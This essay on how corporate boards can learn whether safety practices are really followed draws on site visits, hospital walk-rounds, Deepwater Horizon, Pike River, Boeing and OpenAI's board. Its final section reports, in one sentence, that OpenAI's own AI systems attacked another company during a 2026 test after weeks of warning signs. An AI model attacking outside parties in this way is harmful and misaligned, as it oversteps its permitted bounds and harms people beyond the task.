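Adams and Ferreira's model supports the concern that a chief executive will disclose fewer problems if each disclosure brings him a harsher board. Routine checks won't change that unless they are likely to find what he left out. A board can reduce the harm by reacting differently to problems he volunteers and problems it discovers. If he reports stuck valves himself, directors can ask what he needs and when the replacements will arrive. If an auditor finds the valves and he had known about them for three months, directors should spend the meeting on why he didn't report them.

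## What directors learn from visits and informal conversations

Directors can go to a refinery and ask about problems such as stuck valves instead of waiting for the chief executive to report them. Many trust what they learn on a visit more than anything in the board pack because they saw or heard it themselves, though there is fairly little evidence that this trust is justified.

### What British directors say about visits

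For her doctoral thesis, *Governing Corporate Culture* (Birkbeck, University of London, 2023), Redmond studied how British boards responded when the 2018 code gave them formal responsibility for culture. She interviewed 47 directors, board advisers and specialists from institutions such as professional associations, and analysed 52 annual reports and six guides to good practice.

Redmond found that boards learned about culture from metrics, mainly the engagement survey, though several of her interviewees thought it measured contentment rather than culture. Boards also learned from what she calls immersion in the business, which meant visiting sites, meeting employees and talking to managers just below the board. Directors noticed culture while discussing other subjects too. During a discussion of the company's outlets, one director saw that the company might be rewarding the wrong behaviour.

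Directors spoke with much more conviction about visits than about surveys. Some met shop-floor workers with no managers present, and one arrived a day or two before board meetings to run focus groups at nearby sites. Advisers had also seen directors travel to meetings without speaking to employees. One described a group that flew in for a meeting, had dinner together, met again in the morning and left for the airport.

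Redmond reports that directors found it "surprisingly difficult" to name anything concrete that had come of their visits. One director could offer only "bits and pieces". The best example came from a director who asked a quite senior employee at head office what the chief executive meant by telling people to challenge things more. The employee thought it meant that people should challenge themselves to work harder. The director checked, and the chief executive had meant that people should speak up. A survey could easily have missed this misunderstanding, because the employee could honestly have agreed that management encouraged challenge.

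Visits may be useful despite the shortage of examples, because a visit may prompt a better question six months later, when the director may not remember where the question came from. But Redmond's interviewees were describing their own methods, and nobody compared a director's impression of a site with how people there worked.

Directors also valued conversations with the head of internal audit, the human resources director and the company secretary, who see a lot of the company and are somewhat independent of other managers. One board regularly invited ten executives for a drink. But these people all work near the top, and a participant quoted in one of the guides thought it critical to talk to first-line supervisors, who run the teams on the shop floor.

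One director had taken part in a more systematic review, in which the reviewers chose six or seven of the company's key processes and examined how people behaved at each stage. This showed who held power and whether anyone could challenge them. The director called it the best exercise of its kind they had seen. Redmond says it was unusual in her sample and people mentioned such reviews more in connection with financial services.

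At the imaginary refinery, directors might ask how inspections get postponed: who requests a postponement, who can refuse it, and what happened to the last person who did. If the manager who approves postponements is also responsible for the refinery's output, the crew probably knows he would rather postpone. Asking these questions would tell directors more about what Schein calls underlying assumptions than touring the control room would.

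In the American survey by Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, only 20% of 55 companies said their boards engaged regularly with the workforce, for example through site visits. The share was 38% among large companies and 10% among mid-sized ones. The survey described this contact as a way to "reinforce culture and tone at the top". A director who visits a refinery for that purpose will probably do most of the talking and may learn little about its culture.

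### The tour of the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, four senior managers flew by helicopter to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Two worked for BP, whose well the rig was drilling, and two for Transocean, which owned the rig. About seven hours after they landed, the well blew out. The four visitors survived, but eleven people died, and the oil spill was the worst in American history.

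In *Management Walk-Arounds*, Andrew Hopkins, a professor at the Australian National University, reconstructed the visit from testimony to the official inquiry. He wanted to know what four people who had come to emphasise safety were looking at while the rig was becoming more dangerous.

Two companies called their visit to a rig a "management visibility tour". According to Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety*, the visitors came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. They also looked for hazards, including a trip hazard that one of them knew about from another rig. Both companies were running campaigns against hand injuries, so the visitors asked people about protecting their hands.

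Meanwhile, oil and gas were forcing their way up the well. Drillers pump fluid into a well and back out, and the two flows normally match. If more comes out than goes in, something below is pushing it out. Hopkins (2011) argues in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout* that neither company was serious about making this early-warning system work. The crew missed or misread several signs that the well was not under control.

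All four visitors had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. Hopkins thinks that if they had paid attention to the well, they would almost certainly have recognised the signs and stopped the work. They could have started by asking the drillers what they were doing and how they were controlling the risk of a blowout. They didn't ask because, to them, safety meant preventing slips, falls and crushed fingers. The Baker Panel had warned BP about this confusion three years earlier, though its report was about refineries.

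The Australian Pipeliner's *Keynote speech to put safety on the agenda* quotes Hopkins's conclusion that the visitors examined details, but "a biased sample" of them. They focused more on conditions than on behaviour, and more on everyday injuries than on major hazards. Conditions are easier to inspect on a tour. A visitor can see a loose cable, but has to ask how a crew interprets a worrying pressure reading.

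The visitors did not have Hopkins's hindsight about which task would matter. They might also have misread the signs, as the crew did despite knowing about drilling. But they hardly looked at the well, so they could not use what they knew about drilling. This weakens the case for relying on directors who have done the work themselves. A director who knows what a dangerous well looks like may still spend her visit checking handrails, unless she has decided beforehand to ask about the well.

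If the well had not blown out that night, the visitors would probably have left with a favourable impression of the rig's safety, based on seven years of good injury figures and a few conversations about hand safety.

### What walk-rounds changed in American hospitals

The best experimental evidence on visits comes from hospitals, where many senior managers go on "walk-rounds" to observe the work and ask staff about problems. The practice spread widely in the United States and Britain after one health system reported that the rounds had improved safety climate. Later results were mixed. When seven hospitals tried a similar programme, only two kept it up for three years, and those two produced the favourable results.

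In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) ran a fairer test. They randomly selected 92 American hospitals for a study of safety climate, then randomly chose 24 of those for an 18-month programme of walk-rounds. The other 68 were the comparison group.

In each round, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, each spent 30 minutes to two hours in the same work area, watching different people or tasks. Managers also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. They then discussed what they had heard, decided what to do and were supposed to tell staff what had changed. A full cycle took about three months.

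Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. Tucker and Singer compared 56 work areas that had the programme with 138 similar areas that did not. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the first group and stayed at about 3.8 in the second. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and work areas, they estimated that the programme had lowered ratings slightly, by 0.17 points.

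The managers had mostly followed the programme. They visited 91% of the work areas at least once, and the average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. So the visits uncovered problems, and the response to them may be what disappointed nurses.

In one ward, managers saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once and moved it to a larger room. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In one emergency department, the manager spent the whole staff meeting getting people to rank their problems, but the department solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

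Across the work areas that ranked their problems, ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems had been easy. The estimate implies that ratings would improve by about one point more in an area where all the solved problems were easy than in an area where none were. (The paper attributes this one-point gap to a much smaller difference in the share of easy problems, which does not fit its regression.) Solving the most serious problems had no clear link with ratings. In a separate comparison, areas did better when senior managers took personal responsibility for getting more of the problems solved.

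Tucker and Singer did not randomise these choices, so a ward that quickly fixes small things may simply have better managers. Only 24 work areas in eight hospitals had ranked their problems. The hospitals refused to share their incident records, so the study measured nurses' opinions of safety, not whether patients came to less harm. Nurses may have given lower ratings because the programme made them notice hazards they had grown used to. One hospital's safety officer said the programme heightened people's awareness and then caused resentment if no action followed.

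Fixing easy problems may show staff that speaking up is worthwhile, and Tucker and Singer point out that major accidents often come from several small faults combining. But a board should be careful with the finding about easy problems, because the visitors to the Deepwater Horizon were also looking for small problems that were easy to fix.

### Looking for problems or for comfort

In a study of culture in England's National Health Service, Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues distinguished "problem-sensing" from "comfort-seeking". Problem-sensing leaders look for weaknesses that could lead to disaster, including ones they would rather not know about, while comfort-seeking leaders prefer information that makes the organisation look good and find reasons to discount the rest. The public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust described similar comfort-seeking among the trust's leaders.

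The same leader can be problem-sensing about one risk and comfort-seeking about another. The managers on the Deepwater Horizon looked for trip hazards but sought reassurance about the well, because a clean injury record had persuaded them that the rig was safe. A director on a visit may be seeking comfort too if she asks, "Everyone here feels able to stop a job, don't they?", which invites a yes. Asking when somebody last stopped a job and what happened to that person afterwards may reveal a problem.

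*Beyond metrics?* (Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods, 2015) examines what leaders do with the informal information they receive. The researchers interviewed 107 people involved in the quality and safety of English healthcare, including chief executives, medical directors, non-executives and regulators. They use "soft intelligence" to mean both informal information and the work of finding it and making it usable.

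The interviewees had little doubt that such information was valuable, but they did not know how far to rely on it. A nurse's complaint might reveal a serious danger, a single bad day or a personal grievance. Martin and colleagues found that leaders mostly dealt with this in one of three ways:

- They waited until many people reported the same thing.
- They checked what they heard against the figures.
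- They used people's stories to bring to life figures they already had.

Each method is reasonable, but each would probably have led a board to overlook the engineer's warning about stuck valves. Nobody else was reporting the problem, so a board that waited for a pattern would have waited a long time. Her warning also conflicted with the figures, which showed that 98% of the company's valves had passed. A manager looking for a story to illustrate that figure would have chosen a different engineer. Martin and colleagues prefer a more uncomfortable approach, in which leaders seek out many different voices and use what they hear to question their own assumptions.

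The evidence is leaders' own accounts of what they did, so it can't show that hospitals using this approach harm fewer patients. A board also can't investigate every grievance, but directors can decide how much confirmation they need by asking how bad the problem would be if the report were true and how much work it would take to check. For example, they can wait for a second complaint about the canteen, but they should act on the first complaint about a relief valve, because an engineer can test the valve in an afternoon.

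Some experts interviewed for *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* thought it was a good sign when the board's account of the organisation closely matched the staff's. Before a visit, a director can write down something the board believes, for instance that no inspection is more than a month late, and then ask the people who do the inspections about it. A mismatch is worth pursuing, but agreement is less informative because directors and workers can share the same mistaken belief, as many people at BP's refineries apparently did.

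### What makes a visit informative

A director has time for perhaps ten conversations on a visit, so it matters a great deal who they are with and who is listening. Let *k* be the share of people in a group who know about a hazard, and *t* the share of those who would tell her. The chance that at least one of ten people tells her is:

$$1 - (1 - kt)^{10}$$

At the imaginary refinery, 5% of all workers might know about the stuck valves, compared with half of the maintenance crew. Half of those who know might tell a director in private, but only one in ten might do so in front of a manager.

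| Whom the director talks to | Manager present | No manager present |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people from across the refinery | 5% | 22% |
| Ten people from the maintenance crew | 40% | 94% |

The shares are guesses, and the 94% is probably too high because it assumes each worker decides independently whether to speak. A supervisor who has frightened one member of a crew has probably frightened the others. Still, directors who take a friendly walk around the whole site with the refinery manager are very unlikely to find the valves. They could be even less likely to find them if the manager also chooses the ten people.

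This is why the director should choose where to go, preferably late. One of Redmond's interviewees pointed out that most employees don't know what their directors look like, so a director can visit a shop as an ordinary customer. She has to announce a visit to a refinery, because visitors there need safety instruction and an escort, but she can wait until that morning to say which crew she wants to meet. She can also ask for the night shift, and for an escort who doesn't manage the people she will talk to.

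Repeated contact seems to help too. In interviews for *Making soft intelligence hard*, a study of how hospital staff raise safety concerns, one participant said that formal talks about patient safety tended to become stilted, but difficult conversations had become easier with time and familiarity. A director may hear more by visiting two sites three times each than by visiting six sites once, although she would not see the other four.

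A visit is more likely to be useful if the director arrives with one recent decision to trace, such as the last decision to keep a refinery unit running with a known fault. In separate conversations, the director can ask the engineer what she recommended, her manager what he passed on, and the head of the site what he decided and why. If the engineer says she wanted to stop the unit and the head of the site never heard about it, the director has found an example of the management filter.

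A director doesn't need to understand relief valves to notice that three accounts of them differ. Similarly, a visitor to the Deepwater Horizon who couldn't diagnose the well could still have asked the crew what signs they would expect if it were not sealed, and whether they had seen any that day.

Directors also learn more if they combine what they find. Some chairs in Redmond's study opened board meetings by asking directors to report on their recent trips, and on another board the non-executives met alone to compare what they had heard. Suppose three directors visit three refineries and each gets a vague answer about overdue inspections. Each might dismiss it as one manager's poor memory, but three vague answers give them reason to ask for the figures at every site. A director who finds something alarming at one site should raise it without waiting to hear about the other two.

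### The risk of undercutting managers

Many managers dislike this kind of visit, and their objections are reasonable. A supervisor will find it harder to run a crew if its members can take every disagreement to a director. The director hears one side and may report a grievance to the board as fact. Employees can also mistake her casual remarks for orders. If she asks why a unit is shut down, they may think the board wants it running again.

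One of Redmond's advisers described the proper attitude for non-executives as "eyes in, fingers out", meaning that they should see what is happening and not meddle. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with the hospital experiment, where the managers who did best took responsibility for getting problems solved. A director who follows the adviser's rule can't do that herself, and workers who tell her about a problem and see no change may be less willing to speak next time.

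*Making soft intelligence hard* reports that some leaders deliberately separated hearing about a problem from acting on it, so that people could mention a worry without automatically starting a formal process. But people who don't want a formal process may still want the problem fixed. If an engineer tells a director about a faulty valve, the director can ask what she would like to happen and whether her name can be used. Asking matters because if she is the only engineer who tested the valves, everyone will know who complained.

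The director can then take the fault to the manager responsible, ask for a repair date, and make sure somebody tells the engineer the outcome. She should not decide how to repair the valve or who should do it. If she thinks people are in immediate danger, she should tell whoever is in charge of the shift at once, as any other visitor should.

A board can avoid many quarrels over site visits by agreeing the rules with the chief executive beforehand. The rules could let directors ask anyone anything but give no instructions, and require them to raise what they find with the responsible manager before the board discusses it. The manager might use that time to prepare an excuse, but could also correct a misunderstanding or start fixing the problem. If the concern is about the manager, the director should take it to the chair or internal audit instead.

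## How directors can test whether a stated safety practice is followed

When a director traces one decision through a refinery, she learns how people handled that decision, but not whether they usually handle such decisions the same way. To find out, a board can take a rule that the company claims to follow, pick some of the occasions when it applied, and check what people did each time. A rule suits this better than a value such as "safety first" because the board can establish whether people followed it on a particular occasion, for example whether a product had its safety review before it went on sale.

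### How a rule and the work drift apart

Sociologists use the term decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy for show or legitimacy but works as before. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard explanation. Outsiders expect a responsible organisation to have certain things, such as a safety department or a review procedure, and they more readily approve of and fund one that does, whether or not these things help with the work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly. People who applied every rule strictly would get less done and expose the poor fit, so they keep the rules and do the work some other way.

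At a hypothetical refinery, two inspectors must check every repaired valve before it goes back into use, but only one of them works at night. Because he is very good, the day inspector has got into the habit of adding her signature in the morning without checking the valves herself. Managers accurately report that every valve has two signatures. Nobody set out to deceive the board, but it might take an accident for anyone to notice that the second check stopped years ago.

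Meyer and Rowan describe several habits that hide such a gap. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely. They count activity instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats but avoids counting how many it cures. They turn inspection into a ceremony. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan call this confidence "in no way fraudulent", and think it may bring out people's best efforts when the formal rules make little sense. They list boards of trustees among the outsiders who accept an organisation's claims at face value. By that account, a director who never asks how the second check works helps maintain the gap.

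The argument is theoretical, and it applies best to organisations whose output is hard to judge, such as schools. A refinery's safety is harder to judge than its petrol, so decoupling is probably more likely in its safety rules than in its production targets.

Later research found that gaps between policy and practice, known as decoupling, can be innocent or deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac) examined large American companies that adopted share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s,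 under outside pressure to show control over their managers. Some carried out the programmes, but others largely did not. Boards normally approve share buybacks, so directors can take part in decoupling too.

A rule can also fail when everyone obeys it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which people follow the policy but it does little for its purpose. They argue that the second gap has become more common and consequential as outsiders push organisations to do what their policies promise. In their account, organisations respond by adding structure, constantly reforming themselves and often diverting resources from their main goals. For example, a company might hold a review before every launch and fill in forty pages each time without checking whether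 the product could jam, and a director who checked only that the reviews took place would miss the problem.

### How little a value statement predicts

In *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales tested whether companies live up to the values they publish. They found that 85% of S&P 500 companies advertised corporate values on their websites. About 70% advertised integrity and 28% advertised safety. For 197 of the companies, the economists also had anonymous employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers, so they could check whether companies that advertised a value scored higher on it with their own employees.

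Companies that advertised integrity or safety did not get higher scores for it from their employees. The correlation was −0.02 for integrity and −0.01 for safety. With 197 companies, chance could shift a correlation by about 0.14 in either direction, so a link could exist, but it would be too weak for a director to use. Guiso and colleagues suggest that companies with poor safety records may advertise safety to cover for them, and give BP as an example. If many companies did this, the safety correlation should be clearly negative, but it is close to zero.

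Managers' answers matched the websites no better than other employees' did. But in the full survey, which covered more companies, managers scored their employers higher on every value. Their average score for safety was 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.20 for other employees. The difference is small, but it matters to directors because they mostly talk to managers.

The safety result calls for some caution. The researchers grouped safety with health, work-life balance and flexible hours, so a company could count as advertising safety because it let people work from home. The companies had also applied to take part in the survey, and few employers with unhappy staff would volunteer. The comparison comes from a preliminary draft. *The value of corporate culture* (2015), their published article, concentrates on company performance. Performance had no apparent link to the values companies proclaimed,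 but it was better where employees thought top managers were trustworthy and ethical.

Donald Sull and colleagues reached a similar result with different data in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020. They collected the official values of more than 500 large organisations and analysed 1.2 million employee reviews on Glassdoor. They gave each value more weight if the company listed few others, reasonably assuming that a company with a shorter list means each value more. For each of nine values, they then correlated this weight with the share of employees who wrote positively about the value, comparing companies within the same industry. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative.

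People who post reviews are not a random sample of a workforce, and safety was not among the nine values, so this study adds only indirect evidence about safety. Still, the two studies used employees of different companies, different measures and different years, and neither found that outsiders could learn much about a company from its published values. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both listed ethics or integrity among their values before their scandals. A value statement may be worth having because employees can quote it when they object to something, but it gives the board almost no evidence about whether they do.

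### Testing one rule

Suppose a company that makes relief valves for refineries has a rule that no product goes on sale without a safety review. A director who wants to test whether people follow the rule should start by listing the records a real review would leave: a meeting invitation, the file the reviewers read, their comments, and a decision with a date and names. She should write the list before seeing any files, because almost any file looks adequate to someone who has not decided what it should contain.

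To test whether new products get a safety review before launch, a director needs a list of launches from outside the safety department. A product that skipped its review won't be on the department's list of reviews, but it will be in the sales ledger if the company sold it. The director should also ask which sales the company doesn't count as launches. If a manager can avoid the review by calling a new valve a "pilot" or an "upgrade", the company may have a perfect record of following a rule that covers only half its products.

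Then she draws some launches at random and compares the records.

| Record | Compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the reviewers' decision | Date of the first delivery | The valve shipped first |
| Version of the product in the test results | Version the customer received | Engineers changed the valve after the review |
| Conditions the reviewers set | Repairs finished before launch | Conditions were still open when sales began |
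| Exemptions from the rule | Who granted them | The executive responsible for sales approved them |

The date typed on a document is weak evidence of when it was written, because anyone can type any date. An approval dated two days before launch may come from a document that somebody created a week after launch. Calendars, emails and delivery notes are better evidence because people produced them for other reasons.

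The director has to talk to the reviewers alone, ideally to several from different launches, because the files can't show whether they felt free to refuse. She can ask when they received the file, whether the launch date was already fixed, and what they wanted to change. If a reviewer received 200 pages at four o'clock for a decision at five, the company followed the rule on paper, but the review didn't make the launch any safer.

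The last step is to look for a launch that a review delayed or stopped. If one design in ten has a fault serious enough to delay it, the chance that 60 reviews in a row would rightly delay none is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Designers at a company with that record may consult the reviewers early and fix faults before the review, in which case the drafts should show what they changed. If the drafts show no such changes, the reviewers probably can't delay a launch or don't know what to look for. This step is the most likely to reveal a practice that is followed but doesn't achieve its purpose.

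If a reviewer did stop a launch, the director should find out what happened to her afterward. She may have been promoted, or she may have moved to a job where she no longer reviews products. Her colleagues will know which, and it probably affects their decisions more than the written rule does.

### How many launches to check

If the company broke its rule in 10% of launches, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains at least one breach is:

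$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The chance depends heavily on how common breaches are.

| Share of launches that broke the rule | 10 checked | 20 checked | 60 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 70% |

A sample of 20 is much more likely to reveal a rule that people often ignore than one they break only occasionally. If all 20 launches pass, the true breach rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation that applied to 20 launches without an accident. The table assumes many launches. If the company had only 40 and broke the rule in four of them, a sample of 20 would find a breach 95% of the time. A company with a dozen launches a year should check them all.

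Directors can't rely on a sample of files if managers choose it. If a company has had 200 launches and 20 of them breached the practice, a random sample of 20 files has an 88% chance of including a breach. If a manager picks all 20 from the 180 clean files, the chance is zero. A manager might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because a director asked for "some good examples of how the process works".

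Replacing a missing file with another can also hide breaches from a random sample, because files are more likely to be missing when nobody did the work. If half the launches in breach drop out this way, the chance of finding one falls to 66%. A director should treat a missing file as a breach until someone shows otherwise.

Breaches also cluster in rushed launches, because people skip reviews when they are in a hurry. A director who wants to find a breach should therefore look at launches that were already late or took place in the last week of a quarter. Suppose the company rushed 20 of its 200 launches, and six of its ten breaches were among them. A random sample of 20 from all 200 launches would include a breach about two times in three, while a random sample of ten from the rushed launches would include a breach more than 99% of the time. The director can't estimate the overall breach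 rate from rushed launches alone, so the board might sample ten rushed launches and ten others.

How serious one breach in 20 is depends largely on whether anyone at the company already knew about it. If the safety department had found the breach itself, recorded it and recalled the valve, the company can catch its own mistakes. If nobody had noticed it, there are probably other breaches that nobody has noticed either.

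If the board tests the same rule in the same way every year, people will probably learn to produce tidy files for the auditors, and the test will become a ceremony in Meyer and Rowan's sense. The board can reduce this risk by changing which rule it tests, without notice, and by relying on records that people keep for their own purposes. At two hours a file, checking 20 launches takes one person only about a week.

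### Pike River

Even a small check would probably have found the danger at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where a methane explosion killed 29 men on 19 November 2010. The royal commission into the disaster reported in 2012 that, in the 48 days before the explosion, there had been 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 at lower but potentially dangerous levels.

The company's directors knew much less about the gas than the men underground. The safety figures they received were mainly injury rates and time lost to accidents, the same kind of figures that had reassured BP before Texas City. The board's health, safety and environment committee had not met for 13 months. The commission found that the directors had not verified that the mine's safety systems worked. They were distracted by money and production, and had assumed that managers would tell them about any major problem.

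If the 21 most serious reports had been spread randomly across those 48 days, someone who read all the reports from any ten days would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all 21. They probably clustered, so the real chance was higher. Methane is the best-known danger in coal mining, so a director could have asked how often it had reached explosive levels without knowing, as the commission did, that gas would destroy the mine. The mine's regulator, the Department of Labour, did little better. The commission found that it had assumed the company was obeying the law despite ample evidence that it was not.

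### Who can do the checking

Few directors have time to read 20 files themselves, and most would miss things that a specialist would catch. They usually have to ask somebody else to read them, and everyone they might ask has some reason to be lenient with the company.

Internal auditors are the obvious choice, because they know the company, can open its files and report to the board as well as to management. Few boards seem to use them for this. In Board Intelligence's *Gavin Hayes*, an interview with the head of policy at the Chartered IIA, Hayes gave these figures from the institute's 2022 report on culture:

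| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Boards that discuss culture with internal audit | 13% |
| Audit committees that discuss culture with internal audit | 42% |
| Boards and audit committees that request no reports on culture | 52% |
| Boards that have not articulated the culture they want | 23% |

Hayes gave no sample size, and the profession he speaks for would do the extra work, but his explanation is plausible. He thinks many directors regard culture as a gut feeling that nobody can measure or report on. He also found that some boards are more willing to discuss "behaviours" than "culture". A director can avoid the problem by asking whether the valve maker follows its review rule, without mentioning culture.

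Hayes argues that internal auditors give the board information that management has not filtered, since they typically report to the chair of the audit committee. That is true only if management has no power over them. An auditor who hopes to become a divisional finance director in three years has a reason not to embarrass the division. The audit committee can reduce management's power by deciding the head auditor's pay and dismissal itself. It also has to read the auditors' reports, which most members of Commonwealth Bank's audit committee did not do.

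Outside reviewers have no career in the company to protect, but they usually want to be hired again. Managers often choose the reviewers, decide what they will look at and receive the report first. Managers can then tell the board little except the good parts, as Commonwealth Bank's managers once did. A board can avoid some of these problems if it hires the reviewers itself, sets the questions and gets the full report at the same time as management. Proposals for outside audits of AI companies have to deal with the same conflict of interest over who pays the auditor.

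Regulators don't depend on the company for fees or promotions in the same way, and they can demand documents. Most check rules and equipment, but a few have tried to examine behaviour directly. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has supervised behaviour and culture at financial firms as a separate subject since 2011, and described its methods in a 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. Its teams, which include psychologists, read documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings to see how the group reaches decisions and whether anyone challenges the dominant member.

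This approach can find things that aren't in any file. A psychologist observing Commonwealth Bank's audit committee might have noticed that its members left the questions to the chair. But directors and executives behave differently when their supervisor is in the room, and people may be guarded with an interviewer whose employer can punish the firm. The Dutch supervisors have also concentrated on how senior people make decisions rather than on what frontline workers do. Much of the public information about the method's results comes from the central bank itself.

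A board that learns about its company's safety culture from a regulator learns late. It would do better to use several of these checkers and ask them different questions, so that a weakness in one is less likely to affect the others' findings.

### What an expert panel found at Boeing

The most thorough recent comparison of a company's written safety procedures with its employees' accounts was at Boeing. The US regulator, the FAA, lets some Boeing employees do part of its aircraft certification work. These employees, known as unit members, must judge Boeing's planes as the regulator would while Boeing pays their salaries. In 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent study of this arrangement and of Boeing's safety culture.

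The panel that examined Boeing's safety culture included FAA officials and representatives of airlines, labour unions and other aerospace companies' safety units. It conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. It also ran seven surveys, The Air Current reported. The panel published its findings on 26 February 2024.

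Boeing had created a formal safety management system that followed recognised international and FAA frameworks on paper, so someone who read only the documents could have rated the company well. The panel found a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior management and workers, Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Employees described constant changes to training and procedures that confused them, and people responsible for checking the planes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation.

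The panel also looked at how Boeing had reorganised the management of the unit members to give other managers fewer chances to interfere with them. The panel thought this an improvement, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that help decide who is furloughed. Directors would not have learned about those rankings from an organisation chart. Any board can ask who ranks its own safety reviewers when the company cuts jobs.

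The panel's interviews could not measure how often retaliation happened, and an employee who fears it may never have seen any. But the fear causes much of the harm to safety reporting even when no one has been punished. The FAA also ran the programme under review, which might have made its officials on the panel lenient, though the panel still directed recommendations at the agency. In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

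Boeing's directors were already receiving regular safety reports while the panel was at work. The panel had an advantage because it asked people who used the procedures what the procedures meant. A board can do the same with little effort by taking one page of a procedure, asking ten people who are supposed to follow it what they would do in a particular case, and comparing their answers with the page and with each other. If the ten give four different answers, the procedure has little effect on what people do, however well it is written.

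### Pressure that nobody has met yet

These tests all show how people acted under pressures they had already faced. Suppose the valve maker passes all of them. It reviewed every launch in the sample, and one reviewer held up a valve for a month. Then its largest customer, which provides a third of its revenue, says it will buy from a competitor unless it gets a new design by Friday. No launch in the sample was made under comparable pressure, so the sample gives the board very little evidence about whether the company will review this design before releasing it.

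Directors can learn more from the cases closest to a hard one than from checking more past launches, because 200 easy cases contain no more information about a hard one than 20 do. A director can ask what the most expensive safety decision in the company's history was, who made it, and whether that person's career suffered. If the most expensive delay anyone ever accepted cost £50,000, the board knows that the rule holds at that amount, but neither the board nor the executives know whether it would hold at £5 million, though the executives may be sincere in saying that it would.

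Exercises can give directors a limited test of whether a safety practice would be followed. A board could ask managers to work through an imaginary launch with a lot of money at stake and see whether anyone knows who has the authority to stop it. This can reveal a missing phone number or two executives who each think the other decides. It is less useful for judging whether managers would have the courage to stop a real launch, because stopping an imaginary one doesn't risk losing customers.

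Directors can influence the conditions of a hard decision more than the character of the person making it. They can decide in advance that the executive with the sales target can't overrule the safety reviewers, and that the board must be told within a day if anyone tries. They can also be careful about what they ask for. If a launch slips and the chair first asks how soon the company can recover the lost sales, the reviewers will probably hear about it before the next launch and may feel pressure to approve it.

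## What OpenAI's board knew about safety practice, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier AI developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 because directors no longer trusted what he told them, and former executives and directors have since testified about their dealings. In the summer of 2026, the company's own AI systems attacked another company during a test. Warning signs had appeared for weeks, but it is unclear whether they reached the board. Many of these accounts come from people on one side of a dispute, and outsiders know much less about what OpenAI's directors read than about what Boeing's directors read.

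OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, according to The Conversation. In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled both. Three of its six members were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

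### Why the board dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the board and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned five days later, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

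In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly tell whether those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

*Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey published two more specific examples in 2025. In late 2022, she reported, Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, which the company was then preparing. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

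Toner's request for proof is the best example in this case of a director testing a stated safety practice. It required no technical knowledge, only a record made by someone outside the boardroom. But two incidents don't show how often the board received wrong information, and Altman may have been repeating what someone had told him. Directors could have learned more by asking for the joint safety board's decision on every release that year.

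The outside directors seem to have learned most of what they knew about Altman's conduct from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent the directors a 52-page memo, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors therefore had a source that Altman did not control, which few boards have. But because Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's material, the two executives were closer to one source than two. When both signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, the board lost the people best placed to support its decision.

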